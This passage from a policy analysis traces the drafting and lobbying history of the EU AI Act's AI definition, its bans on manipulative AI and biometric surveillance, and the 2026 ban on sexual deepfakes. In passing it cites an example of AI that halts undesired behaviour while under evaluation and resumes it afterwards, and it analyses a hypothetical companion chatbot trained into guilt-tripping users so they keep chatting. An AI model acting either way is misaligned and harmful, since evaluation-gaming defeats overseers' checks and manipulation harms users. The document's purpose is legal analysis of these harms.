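Critics of the broad definition did not think they had won either. Grady's *EU Finally Moving Forward with Machine Learning Act* (2023) welcomed the shift towards machine learning, but the Council's text still included logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) warned that expert systems, search algorithms and decision trees might all fall under the final definition, because the meanings of "learning", "reasoning" and "modelling" are open to dispute.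 Bryson now approves of the result and, in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), calls the Act as a whole "rock-solid".

### How far the OECD explains the wording

Lawmakers may simply have wanted a definition that others already used. The OECD's 2019 definition described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives defined by humans. O'Shaughnessy (2022) noted in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that the Commission's proposal already drew on this definition. Parliament's industry committee also recommended using the OECD definition.

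A wish to match the OECD explains Parliament's text well, but it cannot explain why the Council added a test of inference and kept a shortened list of techniques. The OECD's 2019 definition had neither, so copying it would have made the law broader.

In November 2023, a month before the trilogue ended, the OECD revised its definition to cover systems that infer, from the input they receive, how to generate outputs. The Act's final definition uses almost the same words. However, "infers" had appeared in the Slovenian draft two years earlier, and "explicit or implicit objectives" in Parliament's position in June 2023, so the negotiators were adopting an international definition that already resembled their own drafts.

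Companies had asked for this alignment too. *AI Act updated position* (2022), from AmCham EU, the lobby group for American companies in Europe, called for a clear definition in line with the OECD's. During the trilogue, Insurance Europe's *Key messages in view of the ongoing trilogue discussions* proposed combining elements of the Parliament and Council texts while staying close to the OECD definition. The outcome was roughly what Insurance Europe proposed, but this is weak evidence of influence, because trilogues are meant to combine the two texts and governments have obvious reasons to favour an international standard. The outcome also did little for insurers, since their regression models still learned from data.

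### The guidelines and the fight over logistic regression

Banks kept lobbying to narrow the definition after the political deal of December 2023. In January 2024, seven financial associations published *Understanding Credit Scoring* (EBF, 2024), which proposed new wording for a recital from Parliament's position. Parliament had written that simpler techniques such as decision trees could also create legal gaps, "in particular" when combined with machine learning. The associations wanted to add linear and logistic regression to the examples and change "in particular" to "only", so that these techniques would count as AI only when combined with machine learning. The final Act does not include this wording.

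The Commission's guidelines gave the banks another chance to narrow the definition. IIF (2024), a global association of financial institutions, told the Commission that the definition should not capture traditional statistical methods. On 5 December 2024, *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission had told member states it considered one such method, logistic regression, to be AI. Two months later, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over the technique was holding up the guidelines. They came out the next day, 6 February 2025. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025), by the news service MLex, summarised them as excluding logistic regression, as banks had requested.

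This is the strongest evidence of influence in the history of the definition, because the request was specific, it came first, and the Commission changed its position after hearing it. But financial supervisors held similar views, and their support may have mattered as much as the banks' lobbying. The associations' statement cites the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority as seeing little risk in simple models of this kind. It is unclear from the reports which argument settled the dispute.

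The guidelines, which the Commission formally adopted in July 2025, treat inference as the indispensable feature of AI. Autonomy is a low bar: a system that turns typed-in data into a recommendation by itself has enough. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) then excludes four kinds of system:

- Mathematical optimisation, such as a model that helps a satellite operator allocate bandwidth more efficiently.
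- Basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or displaying sales figures in a chart.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions with a fixed formula.
- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The points tool falls outside the definition, since it follows fixed rules that people programmed. The regression tool is much harder to classify. Paragraph 42 mentions linear and logistic regression under mathematical optimisation, and says that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Yet paragraph 34 gives fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, and the benefits office trained its tool on labelled claims in the same way.

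The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers regression only when it helps to speed up optimisation, so a model that helps decide who gets public benefits would remain in scope. The group also finds a contradiction with recital 12, under which learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing. It calls it "bizarre" to treat a method's long use as a sign that the method is not AI.

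ICCL's reading fits the Act better. Logistic regression is a statistical model, and a computer finds its weights by optimisation, as it does when training a neural network. A network with a single neuron can compute exactly the formula in the benefits example. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025) similarly calls the line between simple statistical models and neural networks arbitrary. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples on either side of the line.

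Financial companies have relied on the other reading, and their supervisors have mostly welcomed it. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, wrote that the guidelines could make the Act's effect on insurance more proportionate than expected. But according to the European actuaries' association (AAE, 2026), EIOPA also asked legislators to use the Digital Omnibus to exclude generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, when they operate under human supervision.

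In April 2026, German banks and insurers feared that the Commission's AI Office was about to reverse its position. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) asks for confirmation that stand-alone regression is not AI, but accepts that it can be part of an AI system if the model is regularly retrained or other components generate its inputs. Under that test, the benefits office could keep its regression tool outside the Act by not retraining it, even as patterns of fraud changed. In June, DAV (2026), the German actuaries' association, still saw considerable room for interpretation.

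AFME, an association of large banks, was still arguing on 23 July, after Parliament and the Council had approved the Omnibus, that static logistic regression should not count as AI. Its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) also asks that the method at least not count as high-risk, and objects to an example in the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. The example is a grade calculator that takes a weighted average, which the draft discusses under the high-risk exemption. Only an AI system would need that exemption, and the calculator does much the same arithmetic as the points tool.

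## The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) bans the sale and use of AI that manipulates people into decisions that harm them, and Article 5(1)(b) does the same for AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of groups such as children. The bans were broadest in a draft that leaked in April 2021 and narrowest in the proposal that the Commission published a week later. The Council and Parliament then widened them again, largely in ways that consumer and civil rights groups had asked for, but it is harder to connect the text to companies' requests.

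### The leaked draft and the proposal

The draft leaked on 14 April 2021 and, according to Tech Monitor, dated from January. Hogan Lovells' *AI & Algorithms (Part 2)* (2021) describes a ban on AI that manipulates people through "choice architectures" (the way options are laid out) or other elements of a user interface. The draft also banned using information about people to target their vulnerabilities. Either ban applied if someone behaved or made a decision to their detriment. Edo's forum post *A new proposal for regulating AI in the EU* quotes a passage that also covered manipulated opinions.

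A video app that starts the next clip automatically could have fallen under this wording if AI controlled the feature and users lost sleep because of it. Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* reported that legal commentators called the proposed article vague, while digital rights activists thought the bans were too narrow.

The official proposal of 21 April "differs substantially" from the leak, according to Allen & Overy's *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021). *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reproduces the new wording. The first ban now covered only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" used "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The second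 protected only people who were vulnerable because of their age or a disability. The text no longer mentioned interfaces or opinions, and a purely financial loss no longer counted.

The Commission illustrated the first ban with an inaudible sound that makes truck drivers drive longer than is safe, and the second with a talking doll that encourages a child to attempt dangerous challenges. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought these examples "border on the fantastical" and expected the bans to have little practical effect. They argued that few companies would admit to intending manipulation and that harm often builds up without any single serious event.

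The word "subliminal" excluded even more. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a briefing by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gives the example of a system that uses sensors to work out when someone is thirsty and then shows them an advert for Coca-Cola. The person may not know why the advert appeared at that moment, but the technique isn't subliminal because they can see the advert.

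The public consultation cannot explain this narrowing, because Google replied in July 2021 and Facebook in August, months after the change. Companies may have spoken to officials in private between January and April, but there are more ordinary explanations. In the proposal, the Commission argued that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulation of adults. Its new wording also resembled the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law banning practices that "materially distort" what people buy. Officials may have replaced a vague text with language that courts already knew.

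### Who asked for a wider ban

The Future of Life Institute's briefing summarises what several organisations asked for in the summer of 2021. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted the words "in order to" removed, because they would require proof of intent, and wanted the ban to cover economic and societal harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, wanted the ban to apply to any manipulative technique. European Digital Rights and Amnesty International objected that the list of vulnerabilities was too short.

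Facebook and Google complained that the meaning of "subliminal technique" was unclear. The Future of Life Institute cited both companies to support its proposal to delete the term. However, a company that calls a term unclear may want it broadened, narrowed or just defined.

The next three versions moved mostly towards the campaigners.

| Version | Technique in (a) | Intent to distort behaviour | Harm | Vulnerabilities in (b) |
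|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, dated January 2021 | Choice architecture or other parts of an interface | Not required | Any detriment | Any, if the system uses information about a person or group to target them |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Subliminal | Required | Physical or psychological | Age, physical or mental disability |
| Council position, December 2022 | Subliminal | Not required if the effect is there | Physical or psychological | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
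| Parliament position, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Not required if the effect is there | Significant | An open list that also names personality traits |
| Final Act, 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Not required if the effect is there | Significant | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |

Parliament's amendments added the new techniques, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says. *Red Lines* also attributes the reference to people's social or economic situation to Parliament, but the Council's text already covered such situations six months before Parliament voted. The Council's text had also made a system's effect sufficient for the ban to apply, even without intent.

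Other changes narrowed the ban. The 2021 proposal required only that a system materially distort behaviour. Parliament added that the system must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The word "significant" extended the ban to financial harm but excluded minor harm of any kind.

BEUC has the best claim to have influenced the text. More than a year before the Council's position, it asked for the intent test to be removed and for economic harm to be covered, and it got most of what it wanted on both points. The campaigners' other requests were less successful. The final ban covers harm to groups but still not societal harm, and the list of vulnerabilities grew by only one item. No distinctive phrase in the law comes from the successful requests, and "objective or effect" is a common legal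 formula. Parliament's test of an informed decision follows the definition in the 2005 directive almost word for word, so it can be explained without lobbying.

Meta sent its 134-page paper during the trilogue, too late to affect any of these changes except the final compromise. In that compromise, the negotiators closed the list of vulnerabilities and dropped personality traits from it, which suited companies that build personality profiles for advertising. But Corporate Europe Observatory focuses on Meta's requests about foundation models and mentions none about manipulation.

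Neither Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* nor Future of Privacy Forum's history of the clause links any of the wording to advertisers or games companies. Trade associations such as IAB Europe, which represents online advertising, and DOT Europe, which represents internet platforms, had an obvious interest in a narrow ban, but that isn't evidence that they asked for one.

### Academic definitions in the Commission's guidelines

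Parliament's text left its main terms undefined. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, published definitions for them in August 2023, while the trilogue was under way. They proposed that a system is purposefully manipulative if three things are true:

- It has an incentive to change people, for example because its training rewards it for doing so.
- It acts as if it were planning to change them, whether or not it reasons as a human would.
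- It does so covertly.

They added that covertness is an imperfect test, because people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it.

They also wanted the ban to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. A recommendation system can change what someone likes now but affect what they do only much later, when the link is hard to prove. They wanted to replace "personality traits" with a broader category of psychological traits, including how suggestible a person is.

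The legislators adopted none of this. The final Act doesn't define the techniques, and the negotiators removed personality traits altogether.

The paper's ideas reappeared in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, published in February 2025. Franklin and colleagues had recommended defining subliminal techniques broadly, to include cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions and values. The Commission lists the same three possibilities in the same order. It also extends the ban to effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, which is close to what Franklin and colleagues wanted for preferences and restores some of the leaked draft.

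The paper and the Commission's text give a nearly identical example of AI that notices when it is under evaluation, halts its undesired behaviour and resumes it "once the evaluation period is over". Both cite the same 2020 article. This is the clearest match between a request and an official text in the history of the ban. The Commission may have taken the passage from the paper or from a consultation reply that repeated it. The researchers also thank Risto Uuk, who wrote the Future of Life Institute's briefing, so the academics and campaigners were not entirely independent of each other.

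### Lawful persuasion and personalised advertising

The Commission writes in the guidelines that the bans need to be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The most important distinction for advertisers is between manipulation and "lawful persuasion". DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes the Commission's description of persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the system should allow free and informed consent and comply with other laws.

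According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative if it complies with the ban and the EU's data protection, consumer and platform rules. An online shop can therefore use AI to show running shoes to runners. But a lender that uses AI to target people in poor postcodes with predatory loans may be breaking the ban by exploiting their economic situation.

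ICCL had asked for something much stricter in its *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2024), which argued that behavioural advertising is a manipulative technique and that the Commission should treat it as prohibited. ICCL's investigation had found advertising systems with codes for people's mental health, depression, substance abuse and gambling. Cohen (2023) had argued that the original draft's test for subliminal messages missed AI's ability to find and exploit the weaknesses in an individual's decision-making.

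The Commission's guidelines largely repeat the Act in not banning behavioural advertising as such, although the refusal looks like a success for the industry. Under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law. The ban therefore poses little risk to advertisers that follow the other rules, and those that break them were already liable, although the AI Act's maximum fine is higher than the one in data protection law.

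The Commission gave games companies a similar answer. It accepts that AI in toys and games generally brings benefits, but objects to systems that exploit young users by encouraging excessive play with unpredictable, personalised rewards.

Under the guidelines, a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam uses a deceptive technique, but one that occasionally makes things up may not, if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. Telling people that they are talking to a machine also reduces the risk of deception. During the trilogue, Google and Microsoft asked legislators to limit transparency duties to deepfakes or to images, audio and video, which would have left out many text chatbots. The request failed, and the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI.

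### A chatbot that discourages users from leaving

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. The company trained it to keep conversations going, and it learned to do this by making users feel guilty. When users write that they have to go, it replies that it will be lonely and that they always leave when it needs them. One user, a lonely man of 40, stays up later and later, stops seeing his friends and becomes depressed.

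The leaked draft would probably have covered this case, because the chatbot manipulates his decisions and he is worse off. The company's lawyers might have argued, however, that a conversation is not an "element of a user interface".

Under the 2021 proposal, the case fails at the first step. The man reads every word of the chatbot's replies, so the technique is not subliminal. Even if it were, the authority would have to show that the company used it in order to distort his behaviour. The company could answer that it only wanted to make the conversations more enjoyable. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities wouldn't apply, because he is neither a child nor disabled.

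The final wording sets five tests, and the case has to pass all of them.

The first is the technique. The ban can now cover a message the man can see, because Recital 29, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". It can also cover pleading that nobody programmed, because the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulation from its training. The provider has a defence if the behaviour is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions, but that defence would be weak if the company had seen the pleading in its own tests and done nothing. The chatbot may also be deceptive, since it says it is lonely and the company has no evidence that it is.

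The second test, an objective or effect, is easier to meet than the old test of intent. Suppose the company finds that 90 out of 100 users leave within a minute of saying goodbye to a neutral version, but only 60 do with the version that pleads. The pleading then keeps about 30 more users in every 100 in the conversation, whatever the company intended.

The same figures help with the third test, material distortion, which requires a substantial influence on behaviour. The usual benchmark is the average person in the group the system targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, as it can be in a companion chatbot, the authority may look at the individual user instead.

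The fourth test is whether the chatbot appreciably impaired the man's ability to make an informed decision. For the Commission, an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour. The company could argue that the man knew he was talking to a program and chose to stay, but he could not have known from an "AI" label that the program had learned to make people feel guilty. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that such labels protect users at all and cites evidence that they can deepen trust in a chatbot.

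Significant harm is the hardest condition to prove. Months of isolation and depression might qualify, but ten extra minutes of chatting would not. The Commission's factors include severity, cumulative effects, duration and the person's vulnerability, so the ban can in principle cover the kind of slow harm that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the 2021 draft would miss. There must still be a plausible causal link. Lonely people are more likely to use companion chatbots, so a high rate of depression among heavy users would be weak evidence that the chatbots caused it. The company's test shows that users take longer to leave when the chatbot pleads with them, but not that the pleading makes anyone ill. Finding that out would require comparing the two versions over months.

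Krook expects cases to fall outside the ban when a chatbot reinforces a person's low mood over weeks or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. The guidelines also place companion systems outside the ban if they are designed to be engaging but avoid manipulative or deceptive practices. A company could therefore replace messages that make users feel guilty with a cheerful question about their day, keep many of the same people talking and have a much better defence.

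The case is simpler if the user is 14. The second ban covers vulnerabilities due to age and doesn't require any particular technique. The Commission gives the example of addictive design that keeps young users dependent on an app. The authority would still have to show material distortion and a reasonable likelihood of significant harm. The 2021 proposal also protected minors, but only from systems used in order to distort their behaviour.

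Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2025. The final version of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is dated 29 July 2025. Authorities can also act against companion chatbots under older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind one such chatbot, Replika, €5 million under the EU's data protection law, without having to prove that the chatbot had manipulated anyone. It cited the lack of a valid legal basis for using people's data and inadequate age checks.

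## Bans on biometric surveillance and on sexual deepfakes

The ban on manipulative AI mainly restricts companies, but the bans on biometric surveillance also restrict the police, so the governments negotiating in the Council were deciding on limits to their own powers. Leaked and published documents show that many of these governments wanted exceptions, and they got quite a few. In 2026 two of those governments, France and Spain, pushed for a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

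### Four bans in five versions

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained only one of the four bans discussed here, the ban on live facial recognition by the police. It treated software that predicts offending as high-risk. Anyone using AI to read emotions or sort people by biometric traits mostly just had to tell the people concerned. The Council kept this structure in 2022, and Parliament added the other three bans in June 2023.

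The trilogue negotiators therefore had to settle how far the new bans would go. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published the wording that the Council put forward during the final talks. This wording helps to trace where phrases in the Act came from, although parts of it already reflected discussions with Parliament.

| Version | Live facial recognition | Emotion recognition | Biometric categorisation | Predicting crime |
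|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Council position, December 2022 | Banned for police, with wider exceptions | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Banned for everyone | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned for sensitive traits, except in therapy with consent | Banned for individuals and groups |
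| Council's trilogue text, December 2023 | Banned for police, except for victims, serious threats and suspects in 19 types of crime | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned unless the trait is directly linked to a specific crime or threat | Banned only as the sole basis for investigating someone |
| Final Act, 2024 | As in the trilogue text, but with 16 types of crime and an exception for missing persons | As in the trilogue text | Banned for deducing sensitive traits from biometric data, except when sorting datasets | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |

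### Live facial recognition

The ban covers a police system that compares the face of everyone walking through a railway station with a list of wanted people, if it does so in "real time". If officers save the footage and run the same search the next day, the system is only high-risk. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it sets no maximum length for these delays.

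Parliament wanted a court to authorise searches of stored footage, while the Council wanted only the high-risk rules and a duty to notify the authorities. The final Act requires authorisation for most searches for a suspect or convicted person, but not for the first identification of a suspect. The crime need only be "a criminal offence", although Henning had reported from early accounts of the deal that it would have to be serious.

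The ban applies only to law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers' faces is subject to data protection law instead. It also covers only the use of these systems, so a company can still sell them.

France had tried to widen the exceptions when it held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022. According to *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence*, by the civil liberties monitor Statewatch, the French draft would have removed the requirement that a threat be imminent. It would also have let police use the technology to protect physical infrastructure and to look for suspects in any crime punishable by at least five years in prison. The Council's position later that year included the infrastructure exception and the five-year rule, according to a rights group quoted by the trade news site Biometric Update.

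The trilogue removed most of this. Under the final Act, a threat to life or safety has to be imminent, and there is no exception for infrastructure. The police can look for suspects in only 16 types of crime, and only where the maximum sentence is at least four years. This gave governments less than the Commission's original proposal, which covered the 32 types of crime on the European arrest warrant list and set the threshold at three years.

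In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, written for the journalism network Investigate Europe, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In late November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary still wanted a longer list of crimes for which police could use biometric surveillance. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones. A recital in the final Act says that neither prisons nor border control areas count as publicly accessible spaces, but the Council's 2022 position had already left out border areas, so Greece was at least partly defending existing text.

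The governments argue that the exceptions are needed because the police sometimes have to find a kidnapped child or stop an attack quickly. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warned in 2020 that using the technology in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places". Finding one suspect requires scanning everyone who passes, so even a narrow exception affects many people who aren't suspects. The Act limits the exceptions by requiring a member state to first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority to approve each use. In urgent cases the police can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours.

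### Emotions, beliefs and predicted crimes

The ban on emotion recognition is almost word for word the Council's trilogue text. It applies only in "the areas of workplace and education institutions", so the police and border authorities can use the same software under the high-risk rules. Parliament had wanted to ban it for them too. According to minutes cited by Maggiore and colleagues, Denmark's ambassador said on 29 November 2023 that a ban should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar line. The four governments were generally critical of extending the bans to law enforcement. The minutes are good evidence of what these governments wanted. The final ban excludes the police, as they wanted, but does not include Denmark's discrimination test.

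Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the workplace limit means that a call centre may not use voice analysis to check whether its staff sound angry, but may use it on customers. The guidelines also count job applicants as being in the workplace, a point Maggiore and colleagues had described as unclear a few weeks earlier.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", and the Commission applies that limit to the ban. An employer may therefore not infer stress from the rhythm of someone's typing, but software that looks for stress in the words of their emails falls outside the ban. Parliament had proposed a broader phrase, "biometric and biometric-based data".

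France made a more specific request on biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by traits such as race, religion or political opinion. On 24 November 2023, it sent the Council a document saying that the police had to be able to search for people expressing a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The Council's later trilogue text contained a similar exception for traits with a "direct link" to a specific crime or threat, so France probably helped to shape the Council's demand.

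The final Act replaced the "direct link" exception with one for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, followed by an unclear reference to "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues think this leaves the police free to sort people by race or belief. Recital 30 suggests a narrower reading, since its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour. France may not need an exception for its own example, because a badge isn't biometric data.

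Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, had a direct interest in the rules on predictive policing. Spain and the Netherlands are the only member states that admit to using such software. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool" in October 2023. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban a month later.

Parliament's version would have covered predictions of crime by individuals and groups based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The final ban covers only predictions about an individual, and only if they rest "solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. A police force may not use AI to rate someone as a likely burglar from their age, neighbourhood and debts alone, but it may use AI to help officers assess a suspect if objective facts already link that person to a crime. Software that predicts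 which streets will have burglaries is usually outside the ban because it makes no prediction about a particular person.

Both "solely" and the reference to "objective and verifiable facts" appear in the Council's trilogue text, so the governments are the most likely source of these limits. The Council wanted to ban only the decision to investigate someone based on a prediction, but the final Act bans making the prediction itself. It is also unclear how much a police force would have to add to a profile before the prediction no longer rests "solely" on it, and the force's lawyers might argue that one old arrest is enough.

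Parliament's negotiators were divided over the Council's demands. Henning, drawing on press reports, writes that the liberal negotiator Dragoș Tudorache supported them at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Brando Benifei, the Social Democrat leading the work on the Act, opposed them. An official present at the talks told Investigate Europe that the negotiators only began discussing the bans at six in the morning, after negotiating all night. Party loyalty and exhaustion, as well as the interior ministries' arguments, may therefore explain some of the compromises.

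### The national security exclusion

The national security exclusion is broader than any of the exceptions, because it removes a system from the whole Act. The 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council's 2022 position added defence and national security. The final Act excludes systems used "exclusively" for any of the three, whoever carries out the work, so a private company that supplies an intelligence service can benefit too.

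France's support for excluding security and defence is well documented. On 18 November 2022, less than three weeks before the Council adopted its position, the French representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later expressed support. A source on Parliament's side called the exclusion one of the toughest battles and said "we lost it". However, the word "maintained" suggests that France was defending an exclusion already in the draft. Since at least eight other governments also supported it, France's own influence is hard to judge.

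The governments also had a legal argument that did not depend on lobbying. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so an AI law that regulated it might not have survived a court challenge. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objects that the EU's top court has interpreted this exemption very narrowly. She told Investigate Europe that the court ruled in 2020 and 2022 that private companies involved in national security work are still subject to EU law.

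The exclusion's practical effect depends on the word "exclusively". If an intelligence service buys a face-recognition system and later lends it to the police for an ordinary criminal case, recital 24 brings the system back under the Act. Maggiore and colleagues warn that the police could still target a climate demonstration by citing national security. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker thinks the exemptions will have little impact because constitutional and other national laws protect people even where the AI Act does not apply. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less reassured. She says oversight usually begins only after someone's rights have been violated, and the people affected are often not in a position to complain.

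### Police officials and suppliers

Police forces relied on more than their ambassadors. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes the European Clearing Board, a group of police officials from the member states that worked to weaken the Act's safeguards. Police forces have claimed credit for many of the exemptions, but this is better evidence that they lobbied for them than that the lobbying worked, because any lobby has a reason to exaggerate its results.

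There is much less evidence on the companies that sell these systems, though they had an obvious interest in the outcome. Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU* reported that a 2021 Council draft would let private companies provide biometric surveillance for the police. The French draft of 2022 also made clear that identity checks, such as those at airport security or for unlocking a phone, do not count as biometric identification. The final Act excludes these checks too, which helps the companies that make them. But there is also a simple reason to exclude the checks, since they compare a person with their own record and do not search a crowd.

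Maggiore and colleagues do not name any biometric supplier that asked for these changes. This is weak evidence that none did, because ambassadors' minutes would not normally record what a company had told a ministry beforehand. The closest thing to an industry argument was France's warning on 15 November 2023 that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". The minutes do not show whether any company had asked France to make that argument.

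### How the Grok scandal led to a new ban

The ban on sexual deepfakes has a much clearer origin. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and users began making sexual images of real women and girls with it. The research group AI Forensics estimated that there were at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

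At first the Commission relied on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A spokesman quoted by European Newsroom called the law "very clear", and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that the Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. Some members of Parliament thought the existing rules did not go far enough. In IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, the Slovak member Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová argued for banning the systems themselves. The Digital Services Act deals mainly with how services handle illegal content, so it is of limited use against someone selling an app that creates it.

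MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that on 15 January 2026, 57 EU lawmakers from the centre-right to the far left called for a ban on these apps under the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), published on 19 January, the coming debate was likely to focus on stronger and faster enforcement of existing law.

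The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the rules and did not include a ban on nudification apps, but the Omnibus offered a quick way to add one to the Act. Parliament's lead members also left a ban out of their first draft, but Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported that other groups were considering amendments and that the Commission seemed open to the idea. On 26 March, Parliament adopted a position that included a ban by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Members voted on the whole package, so the 45 who voted against it did not necessarily oppose the ban.

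In the Council, France and Spain pushed for the ban on sexual deepfakes with support from Germany and Slovakia, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. The Record also reported that the Council had added the ban to its negotiating position. France and Spain had both resisted limits on how their police could use AI, but this ban targeted products that few governments would want to defend.

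Industry did not openly oppose it either. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), 15 associations, including AmCham EU, DOT Europe and the European carmakers' association, fully supported the principle and asked for consistency with the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. The disagreement was over which general-purpose tools the ban would cover.

*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the Council presidency's wording "overly broad and ambiguous". It argued for the European Parliament's version, which exempted providers with "effective safety measures" and allowed them to keep developing the underlying capabilities. The final law includes a form of both protections. The paper quotes the European Parliament's text, so it cannot have inspired the protections, but it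 may have helped keep them in the final deal.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The new ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A separate point covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

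The European Parliament and Council bar providers from selling a system whose intended purpose is to make this material. Providers also may not sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" this and to correct misuse. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

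An app advertised for undressing people in photos fails the first test, while a general image editor such as Grok's falls under the second. In Parliament's announcement of the final vote, Michael McNamara, one of its two lead members, called the result an "outright ban" on nudification apps. That is true of the specialised apps, but a general tool stays legal if its safeguards are good enough.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list safeguards such as removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself uses the stricter wording "reliably prevent".

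Suppose testers try 1,000 times to make the editor undress a consenting colleague in a photo, and its filters stop all but five attempts. At the same failure rate, 200,000 similar attempts by users each month would produce 1,000 images. The provider could argue that it had reduced the likelihood of such images by 99.5%, while a victim's lawyer could argue that a tool producing 1,000 a month does not reliably prevent them. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, but the provider would struggle to show that its filters were state of the art if competitors' filters let through only one attempt in 2,000.

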